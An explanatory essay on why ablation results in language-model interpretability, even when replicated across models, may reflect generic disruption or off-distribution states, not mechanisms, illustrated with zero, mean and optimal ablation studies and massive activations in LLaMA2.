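# Why an ablation effect that replicates across language models need not reveal a mechanism

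## Ablation and the inference from a repeated result

In an ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a neural network while the network runs, to see what changes without that part's normal contribution. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. In a typical study, the researcher ablates part of a language model and a behaviour fails. The same failure occurs in other models, and the researcher concludes that the part implements the behaviour. That conclusion can be right, but it can also be wrong in all of the models at once, because removing certain parts damages a language model for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour under study.

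### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

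The residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes into the stream stays there for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term without changing the earlier ones, but later layers then read a changed sum and may produce different outputs.

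Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted sum of information from those positions, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes the result through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back to the stream. The values just after the non-linear function are the layer's neurons.

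Normalisation rescales the vector before it enters each attention or MLP block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both versions the divisor depends on the whole vector, so an ablation that removes a few very large entries also changes the scale of all the others in the next block's input.

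Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually compute perplexity on ordinary text rather than on one task, so it is a useful check on whether an ablation has made the model worse in general.

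### Four ways to remove a part

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure the importance of a part as the model's loss with the part ablated minus the loss of the intact model. This difference depends on what the researcher puts in the part's place. Here, A(x) is the part's output on input x, h is an activation vector, and v is a direction of length one.

| Ablation | Formula | What the model loses |
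|---|---|---|
| Zero | A(x) ← 0 | The whole output, constant and varying alike |
| Mean | A(x) ← average of A over a dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset |
| Resample | A(x) ← A(x′), for another input x′ | The link between the output and this input |
| Directional | h ← h − (h · v)v | The component of the vector along v |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice, since nothing in a trained network makes it the natural value for a part that has nothing to contribute. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its usual activations, but they also delete less, because anything constant across the dataset, such as generic grammar processing, survives. When a value is both very large and nearly constant, as with the massive activations in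 the residual stream, zero and mean ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

Directional ablation removes a vector's component along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers often apply it at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes projecting one direction out at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a component that was removed at only one layer.

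The choice of ablation method greatly changes the measured effect. Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task with prompts such as "When Anna and Tom got home, Anna gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Tom". They compared the usual methods with their own, which replaces a part's output with the constant that hurts the model least. For the median part, the performance gap between the intact and ablated model under their method was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resample ablation and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. Neither zero nor the least harmful constant carries any information about the input, so the other 89% of the zero-ablation gap cannot come from lost information. Li and Janson attribute it to what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later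 layers false or incoherent input.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats the types of ablation as different doses of one drug. On its scale, +1 is a part's normal output, −1 is its output on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale depend on the data and vary from prompt to prompt, so two teams that report a zero ablation on different models may have removed quite different amounts of signal.

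The result of an ablation can depend even on where in the code the head is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares ablating a head before the layer's output matrix with ablating it after, where the heads' contributions are already mixed. Across 144 heads, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.057.

### Three conclusions

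If removing part X makes behaviour B fail, the weakest conclusion a researcher might draw is that B depends on X. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity" in this sense. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is more cautious and takes a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence of necessity "under complete removal". The more cautious reading seems better given Li and Janson's figures, since a part may look necessary mainly because the value that replaced it did harm.

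Ablation can also understate how much a model relies on X, because other parts often seem to make up for the loss, a phenomenon known as self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues trace this to parts that were already counteracting X in the intact model, and whose opposition stops mattering once X is removed. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not rely on X.

A stronger conclusion is that X matters more for B than for other behaviours. Supporting this requires comparing the change in B with general damage, a loss of performance across many tasks. The effect is specific if B changes more than general damage of the same size would cause. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how much dependence and specificity can differ. Across six tasks and five models, they used two automated methods to find each task's circuit, the set of parts that seems responsible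 for the model's performance on that task. To test dependence, they compared accuracy after zeroing the circuit with accuracy after zeroing a random set of other parts, matched in number and type. For most tasks, zeroing the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more.

Then they tested each task with the circuits of the other tasks zeroed. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit under one method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. With circuits of individual neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points, so this kind of test can detect specificity when it exists. The circuits of whole heads and layers were important, but they were barely specific because they largely overlapped. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, 17 parts belonged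 to all six circuits, and 14 of those were MLP layers.

The strongest conclusion is a faithful mechanism claim, meaning that a named part performs a named computation when the model runs normally. Ablation alone cannot establish this, however often it is repeated. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) separates finding which parts matter for a behaviour from finding what those parts compute. Its experiment on induction, in which a model continues a repeated phrase the way it went the first time, illustrates the difference. The standard account of induction involves two kinds of attention head. One marks each position with the token that came before it. The other, the induction head, attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there.

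In a small two-layer transformer, disrupting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, so the heads mattered. But when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept only the connections that the standard account requires, those connections explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. Letting the heads also receive some indirect copies of the same tokens raised the figure to 48.6%. An ablation would have identified the right heads without showing that the account explained less than half of their effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that any such account holds for a particular dataset and may fail on another.

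### The inference in steps

The argument from a repeated ablation result runs like this:

1. Removing X impairs behaviour B in one model.
2. Removing the corresponding part impairs B in several other models.
3. A result that recurs in separately trained models is not an accident.
4. Therefore X implements B.

Papers rarely state the argument this explicitly, and good ones include other evidence. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a range of models represent positive and negative sentiment along a single direction, and that ablating this direction removes 76% of above-chance accuracy on a set of film reviews. It also traces some of the heads and neurons involved. Still, a reader who remembers only "many models" and "76%" has steps 1 to 3 and will infer step 4 without noticing.

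Careful people find this inference attractive for good reasons. A model has hundreds of heads and far more neurons, so a researcher who ablates them one by one will find some large effects by luck. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time, four independent models will all give one about once in 160,000 tries. Replication also guards against the quirks of a single model, such as its random starting point, its mix of training data, or an odd head that happened to take on some function. Most removals have little effect, as Michel and colleagues found in 2019 when they tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT, so a removal that hurts performance in model after model looks like a discovery.

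Ahmad and colleagues used the weights of four models to predict how strongly various parts would respond when they disturbed a key neuron. The prediction correlated with the measured response in every model. Treating the models as independently trained, they combined the four results into a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, which is strong evidence against chance. But they also note that the same prediction tracks each part's contribution in the undisturbed model about equally well. The prediction may therefore capture how parts respond to the disturbance or how much they contribute without it. The p-value can't distinguish between these readings, because on either one the correlation is not due to chance.

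The same gap lies between steps 3 and 4. The argument needs the premise, usually unstated, that only X implementing B would make the result recur. Step 3 excludes accidents, but the premise must also exclude every other systematic cause. Whether those causes can be excluded depends on what separately trained models have in common.

Li and Subramani object to a similar inference across tasks. Earlier researchers found, for example, that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of the heads in a circuit, and they took the overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm. The shared heads might simply be ones that every task needs.

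Some recent work treats the premise more carefully. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* repeats its procedure on a second model, DistilGPT2, and again gets a positive result, but claims only that the procedure works there too, not that the two models share a circuit. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of eight models, tests the premise directly. It also ablates a direction that had failed its validation checks, on the reasoning that if erasing this direction changed behaviour too, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some generic way.

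Generic disturbance is the main alternative to a mechanism as an explanation for an ablation effect, and it has two sources. The ablation may remove a part that many tasks need, as with Li and Subramani's MLP layers, or it may push the network into an off-distribution state, an internal state that it does not produce on ordinary inputs.

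## What it means to push a network off-distribution

Training shapes a network's later layers only on the internal states that its earlier layers produce. It doesn't teach the later layers to give sensible outputs on any other state. An ablation that creates an off-distribution state can therefore cause errors that have little to do with what the removed part did.

Nobody can list every state that ordinary text would produce, so researchers work from a sample. They run the model on many inputs, record the activation vectors at one point in the network, and measure how far an altered vector lies from the recorded ones. The simplest measure is the distance to the nearest recorded vector. A finer one fits a flat surface through the closest few dozen vectors and measures the altered vector's distance from that surface. The earth mover's distance compares two sets of vectors by calculating how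 far, on average, the vectors in one set would have to move to match the other. All of these measures need a baseline, since natural states also differ from one another.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 3, comparing altered vectors with the originals by direction and length. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, stayed above 0.99, and the altered vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals. For 90% of natural pairs, the cosine was between 0.997 and 1 and the length ratio between 0.90 and 1.11. The lengths are reassuring, but the cosine is weaker evidence, because a measure that can barely tell two natural states apart may also miss an unnatural one. A better argument in the same paper is that the interventions moved the vectors about equally far at several token positions but had their causal effect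 at only one. If unnatural states in general caused the effect, it should have appeared at the other positions too.

### The constant part and the varying part

How far an ablation moves the network depends on what the removed part normally outputs. That output can be written as

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

where μ is the average output over some reference dataset and δ(x) is the deviation from that average on input x. *Thinking Sparks!* uses this decomposition to explain why ablation methods disagree. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes δ(x) and keeps μ. Resample ablation also keeps μ, but swaps δ(x) for δ(x′), the deviation on another input. Directional ablation works like zero ablation along one direction, since it removes the constant component along v as well as the varying one. A gentler version, which Li and Janson use in one of their experiments, projects around the mean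 and so removes only the variation.

Suppose a part outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half, so that μ is 10 and δ is −1 or +1. The next unit computes max(0, output − 8), which normally gives 1 or 3. Under mean ablation, the unit receives 10 and outputs 2, which is within its normal range. Under zero ablation, it receives 0 and outputs max(0, −8) = 0, which never occurs on natural inputs. Under resample ablation, it outputs 1 or 3, both natural values, but the wrong one half the time.

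Suppose the same unit also receives a signal b, which is 0 or 1, from elsewhere in the network, and computes max(0, output + b − 8). With the first part at its mean, the unit outputs 2 or 3, and later layers can still recover b. With the first part at zero, the unit outputs 0 whatever b is, so zeroing destroys information that the ablated part never carried. A researcher studying a behaviour that depends on b would see it fail, and might conclude that the ablated part computes b.

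Mean ablation can also push a network off-distribution. In this example the mean is 10, a value the part never outputs, so a unit that responds only to values near 10 would activate under mean ablation but not on any natural input. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant for minimizing squared error when the rest of the network depends linearly on the part's output. In a strongly non-linear network, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor replacement.

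Zero is sometimes an ordinary value for a neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of neurons that respond differently to English than to other languages. On English text, their values lie within about half a standard deviation of zero, while their average on other languages is about 1.5 standard deviations away from their English average. Zeroing these neurons on English text has almost no effect, but replacing their values with their average from other languages does have an effect. Someone who tried only zero ablation might well conclude that these neurons don't matter for English.

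Whether zero is close to the mean also varies from model to model, so repeating a zero-ablation across models may not repeat the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the 1% of units most responsive to grammar in seven models, and compared the damage from zeroing them with the damage from setting them to a mean. The two sets of results correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The paper notes that average activations in the five high-correlation models are tiny, around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, whereas those in GPT-2 often differ clearly from zero. Zeroing these units is therefore almost the same as mean-ablating them in Llama, but not in GPT-2.

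### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Resample ablation looks like the safest choice, since every value it inserts comes from a real run of the model. But a state can be unnatural even if each of its values is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple picture. Suppose the natural states are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. One natural state lies on the right-hand edge, at c + (r, 0), and another on the top edge, at c + (0, r). Combine the first coordinate of the one with the second coordinate of the other. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

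√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, which is outside the disc.

For most other shapes too, some swaps of coordinates between natural states produce an unnatural state. If every swap gave a natural state, a researcher could build any combination of natural values by swapping in one coordinate at a time, so every such combination would be natural. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Real activations don't fill such a box. Li and Janson point out that one can usually recover a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a combination the model has never produced. By this strict standard almost every ablation is off-distribution, so we can't use the label to separate good experiments from bad ones.

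Some ablations move the state much further off-distribution than others. In the disc example, mean ablation sets the first coordinate to its central value, which keeps the state inside the disc. Zero ablation sets that coordinate to 0. If the centre's first coordinate is 10 and the radius is 1, the new state is at least ten radii from the centre. Zero ablation has a similar effect on massive activations, because their typical values are far from zero. But mean ablation works better here because of the region's shape. If the natural states formed a ring instead of a disc, the mean would lie in the hole, where there are no natural states.

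Grant and colleagues also measured the divergence that three methods cause in language models. The first, mean-difference patching, takes the difference between the average activation vectors of two conditions and adds it to an activation vector. The second replaces a vector with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions carry a variable and swaps the values along those directions between inputs. They tested the first two on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the third on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. For all three methods, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. None of these methods is an ablation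 in the sense used here, although a DAS swap closely resembles resample ablation within a few directions. If methods that aim to keep the model working normally leave the natural distribution, setting a part to zero probably does too.

### When leaving the distribution does harm

Grant and colleagues separate harmless divergence from what they call pernicious divergence, and do not conclude that these methods are invalid. The clearest harmless case is a change that has no effect on later computation. If W is the next weight matrix and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v doesn't change the product even if h + v never occurs naturally. Similarly, if the later layers use only the sign of some value, changing that value from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output, even if a 5 is unusual given the rest of the state.

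Pernicious divergence can switch on a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show how. Its state has four numbers, and one of its three units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This unit outputs 0 on all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). On this new state, the unit outputs 0.5, the other two units output 0, and the network's answer flips from B to A. The researcher hoped for this flip, but it came from a unit that is inactive on both natural class-A states, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises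 class A.

A divergence can also do harm that the researcher doesn't see. In an extension of the same example, the newly active unit has no effect on the answer in one context, but in another it changes the answer by adding to a signal that would have been too weak by itself. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, so they recommend that researchers report how far their interventions diverge and repeat them in varied contexts.

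Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Adding a vector that W maps to zero doesn't affect a claim about what the whole matrix multiplication computes, but it could mislead someone making a claim about the individual products of weights and activations, which do change. In an ablation study, "the behaviour fails when this head outputs zero" is a claim about the altered network, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the head ever outputs zero naturally. "This head computes the answer in normal runs" is a claim about the intact network, and the altered run supports it only if the behaviour failed for a reason that bears on normal runs. Showing that the network was off-distribution is therefore not enough to refute a finding. A critic also needs some reason to think that the unnatural state caused the failure and that the claim requires a different cause.

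An intervention's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it worked for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. They then tested whether distance could be used to identify which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had worked through a planted pathway. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the nearest natural state and distance from the local surface scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about the gender of pronouns, and never above 0.62 on any task. A score below 0.5 means that the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended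 to lie closer to natural states than the others.

A test on the later layers did better. Liu and Chen held each later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. The test identified the wrong-mechanism cases with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. As in the disc example, checking each coordinate separately doesn't catch an unnatural combination.

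Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in models they had not modified. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, a subject–verb agreement task in which they had barred DAS from using the directions that carry the information. The low figures are reassuring for methods that try to produce a particular answer, although the test can miss unnatural combinations. They are less reassuring for ablation, because an ablation experiment counts as a success when the model gets worse, which almost any disturbance can cause, while a patching experiment succeeds only if the model gives one specific answer, which random disturbance will seldom produce.

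### How much of an effect comes from the replacement value

Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's name for their method of inserting the least harmful constant. That constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x with A set to a), M(x) )

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction and L measures how far the ablated model's prediction departs from it. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

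Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that doesn't depend on the current input. The value is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and a random draw can't do better on average than the best constant. The loss under optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, is therefore a lower bound on the loss under the other three. Li and Janson attribute any loss above that bound to spoofing.

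In GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the bound is very low. Averaged over all attention heads and MLP layers, zero ablation raised the loss by 0.0584, resample ablation by 0.0559, mean ablation by 0.0405 and optimal ablation by 0.0035. Mean ablation is usually the more careful choice, but its average effect was still over eleven times as large as the loss of information required. Li and Janson's zero ablation was also milder than many, because they didn't ablate the first token position. That position is the same for every prompt, and heads often attend to it when no other token stands out, so their figure excludes the damage from removing an attention sink.

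A natural replacement can also mislead. In these results, resample ablation did almost as much harm as zero ablation, although it inserts only values that the part produces. Li and Janson explain this with a model that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on a single part to distinguish them. With no information from that part, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the part instead sends its value for x′ while the input is x, the model puts all its probability on the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. Every internal state in that run might be natural, but the model does worse than it would with no information because it is confident in the wrong answer.

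Counterfactual ablation avoids much of this by replacing a part's output with its value on a nearly identical prompt, in this case one with different names. For the median part, the optimal-ablation effect was 88.9% of the counterfactual effect, so the two methods gave nearly the same result. But the average counterfactual effect was 0.0296, more than eight times the average optimal-ablation effect, so for some parts the counterfactual value still did a lot of harm.

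Optimal ablation has limits. If a part normally sends precise information, there may be no neutral constant to replace it with, and some false information will get through. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the search may find a constant that makes the model solve the task by a route it doesn't normally use, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks. In the example with outputs 9 and 11, the best constant would probably be near 10, so optimal ablation would measure the value of telling 9 from 11 but not the value of keeping the next unit above its threshold of 8. This makes it a suitable test of whether the part processes information, but not of whether the part supplies a constant on which later layers depend, because optimal ablation supplies a constant too.

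### One head under two methods

An independent researcher reported on an online forum that zero and mean ablation gave very different results. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find out which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 prompts that each contained a repeated token. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing the head that mattered most for the model's accuracy on the task cut it by only 12%. Replacing the first head's output with its average instead raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the activation by more than about 14%.

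In terms of the decomposition, the feature depended on the head's constant part, or on the network not being disturbed by zeroing, and hardly at all on how the head's output varied from prompt to prompt. Based on the first result alone, the researcher had half-drafted a write-up claiming that one head drives one feature.

This doesn't show that the head is uninvolved. The average came from the test prompts, which all contained a repetition. If the head's output signals that something is repeating, that signal is roughly constant across the dataset, so it is part of μ and survives mean ablation. An average over text without repetitions would have been a better test. When Li and Subramani reran their own experiments with mean ablation, they averaged over corrupted versions of the task's prompts, in which the relevant information is different. The evidence is also thin because it covers only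 one model and one layer, the effect sizes come from a single run, and the researcher didn't try resample ablation. A small effect for every head could mean that many heads contribute a little, or that several can each do the task alone.

Zero and mean ablation don't always disagree so badly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero, mean and counterfactual ablation to test whether Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct has separate groups of neurons for four domains of tasks. With all three methods, ablating the neurons for one domain mostly hurt performance in that domain. Counterfactual ablation had the largest effects. When applied to the language neurons, it lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points in the other domains. The three methods disturb the network in different ways, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is a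 by-product of any one replacement value. General disruption of the network would probably also have lowered accuracy more in the other domains.

### Two sources of general damage

Ablation can cause general damage either by pushing the network into off-distribution states or by removing a part that many tasks need. Removing such a part lowers performance on all those tasks even if the network stays close to its natural states.

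Suppose the part that outputs 9 or 11 marks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Mean ablation replaces its output with 10 on every input. The next unit outputs 2, well within its normal range, so the units after it need not behave strangely. But the model can no longer tell singular from plural by this route, because no constant can carry the distinction. It therefore gets worse at choosing verbs, pronouns, and anything else that depends on the distinction. A researcher who tested only pronouns might mistake the part for a pronoun mechanism.

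Mean ablation therefore reduces the damage from off-distribution states, but not the damage from losing a widely used part. If an effect disappears when a researcher switches from zeroing to averaging, the zero-ablation result probably came largely from the missing constant or an unnatural state. If the effect remains, the part seems to carry information that the behaviour uses, but dozens of other behaviours may use it too. The MLP layers that appeared in all six of Li and Subramani's circuits, and some attention heads in early layers, seem to be widely used in this way.

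*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests how much general damage mean ablation can still cause. Mean ablation of the 1% of units most responsive to grammar lowered performance on grammatical tests by 7.88% on average, while mean ablation of randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%, nearly three quarters as much. The random units may have carried information needed for the grammatical tests, or their average values may have been a poor fit with the rest of the network's state. We can't tell which from these two figures alone.

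## Massive activations and attention sinks: what zeroing them removes

The part that outputs 9 or 11 has a close counterpart in many real language models. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few scalar values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly change from text to text. They called these values massive activations, loosely defined as values that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In one middle-layer state of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, only four of about 40,000 values met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

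In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occupy two of the hidden state's 4,096 entries, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token. Setting them to zero makes both models' performance collapse, even though every other value in that hidden state is unchanged. To interpret that collapse, we need to know what the massive activations do.

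### How the values arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to their source in the Llama and Qwen models. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them into the residual stream all at once. Later layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same entries, so the massive activations persist through most of the network. Near the end, another MLP cancels them by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

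An MLP layer can write such large values because many modern designs, including Llama's, multiply two projections of the same input. For the entries where massive activations appear, the weights behind the two projections point in almost the same direction, so the output is roughly a square:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalised input vector, s is a unit vector, and λ is a very large number. Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output, and a vector nearly perpendicular to s produces almost no output. All the affected entries depend on the same direction s, which explains why they become large together and stay in nearly the same ratio.

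The first token points along s because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. In trained models, this map turns nearly any token towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary of LLaMA2-7B and found that 31,887 of its 32,000 tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they turn towards s in much the same way.

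### From huge values to a constant bias

Before an attention layer reads the residual stream, Llama's normalisation divides each vector by its root mean square. Across 100 texts, Sun and colleagues measured average values of 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 for the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B. If we assume that the other 4,094 entries of the same vector have a root mean square of 0.3, the divisor is

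√( (2,557² + 1,507² + 4,094 × 0.3²) / 4,096 ) ≈ 46.4

The 4,094 ordinary entries contribute about 368 to a sum of squares of 8.8 million, so the two huge values almost entirely determine the divisor. Division reduces those two values to 55.1 and −32.5, and a typical entry of 0.3 to 0.0065. The attention layer therefore receives two sizeable numbers and thousands of near-zeros, which preserve very little of whatever distinguished one first word from another.

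This normalised vector varies less across texts than the massive activations do. The larger activation had a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of its average. But the two activations keep nearly the same ratio, and if both grow by 5%, the divisor also grows by 5%, so the normalised values are still 55.1 and −32.5. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly reports that once a token has massive activations, its hidden state stays highly consistent across layers, even on very different inputs.

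Each attention head multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values.

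At the first token, the key is approximately

55.1 k₁ − 32.5 k₂

where k₁ and k₂ are the rows of the key matrix for the two huge entries. (This leaves out the learned scale in the normalisation, which doesn't depend on the text either.) The rows don't change after training, so the key is almost the same in every text. The same reasoning applies to the value.

In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this constant key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The first token then receives most of the attention regardless of its content, which makes it an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the attention scores for tokens with massive activations tended to be slightly positive, while many other scores were negative.

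A modest gap in scores can give one token most of the attention. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and a head gives the first a score of 1 and each of the other 99 a score of −5. Softmax then gives the first token 80% of the attention and leaves 20% for the rest. Most of the head's output is a fixed vector, called a bias, that it adds regardless of the text. When Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution from the rest of the attention output in LLaMA2-7B, they found that it was nearly identical at every position and very similar across texts.

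A head may benefit from such a bias because softmax makes its attention weights add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes sinks as a way for a head to do nothing, which works because the value vectors at these tokens tend to be small. The head can put its attention on a token that contributes little instead of mixing in irrelevant content from other tokens.

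### The arithmetic of zeroing

Setting the values 2,557 and −1,507 to zero lowers the root mean square of the vector from 46.4 to 0.3. Normalisation divides by the root mean square, so the ablation also makes the other 4,094 normalised entries about 155 times larger. A typical entry of 0.3, for example, reaches the attention layer as 1 instead of 0.0065.

That factor depends on the assumed 0.3. In the LLaMA2-7B state described above, the fifth-largest value was about 157, which is smaller than the other four but still much larger than a typical entry. If it belongs to the first token and the researcher leaves it in place, the remaining root mean square is about 2.5, and the factor is about 19 instead of 155. Either way, the ablation greatly amplifies entries that normalisation had shrunk almost to zero.

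The key at the first token is now a combination of thousands of entries at full strength, and nothing in training made that combination match other tokens' queries. In the 100-token example, suppose the first token's score drops to −5 like the rest. Each token gets 1% of the attention, so the combined share of the 99 ordinary tokens rises from 20% to 99%. The head adds about five times as much content from them as before and no longer adds the constant vector.

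Zeroing the massive activations once can cause this in every later layer, because the residual stream would have carried their values to all of them. Each layer also receives the distorted outputs of the layers before it. A failure in arithmetic, translation or grammar would be unsurprising after such an ablation, even if the massive activations carried no information about numbers, languages or syntax.

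### Zero and mean replacement in LLaMA2

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the network run normally. Zeroing them raised perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.47 to infinity in LLaMA2-7B and from 4.88 to 5,729 in LLaMA2-13B. Guessing evenly among LLaMA2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000, so the damaged 7B model must have assigned almost no probability to some of the tokens that came next.

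They then set the same activations to their average values, calculated from 100 texts in a different dataset. Perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 in the smaller model and 4.88 in the larger one. On PG-19, a collection of books, it rose from 8.57 to 8.59 in the smaller model and did not change in the larger one.

The later layers therefore depended on the constant part of these activations, μ, while the small deviations δ(x) made almost no difference to prediction. If zeroing massive activations removes a particular ability, it is wrong to conclude that the activations encode that ability, because the models can do without the part that varies with the input.

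Zeroing the massive activations also set them far from their usual values. In LLaMA2-7B, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the largest activation's mean. In LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations vary less, it is about 87 standard deviations away.

Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of median size, and performance didn't drop, which rules out the idea that removing any handful of values breaks the model. But the control matched the main ablation only in the number of values. Zeroing the two largest activations at the first token moves the vector by a distance of about 2,970, while zeroing two entries of 0.2 moves it by about 0.28, ten thousand times less. So we can't tell from this control whether the damage came from losing those particular values or from making such a large change. Mean replacement is more informative because it changes the same entries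 and the models still work.

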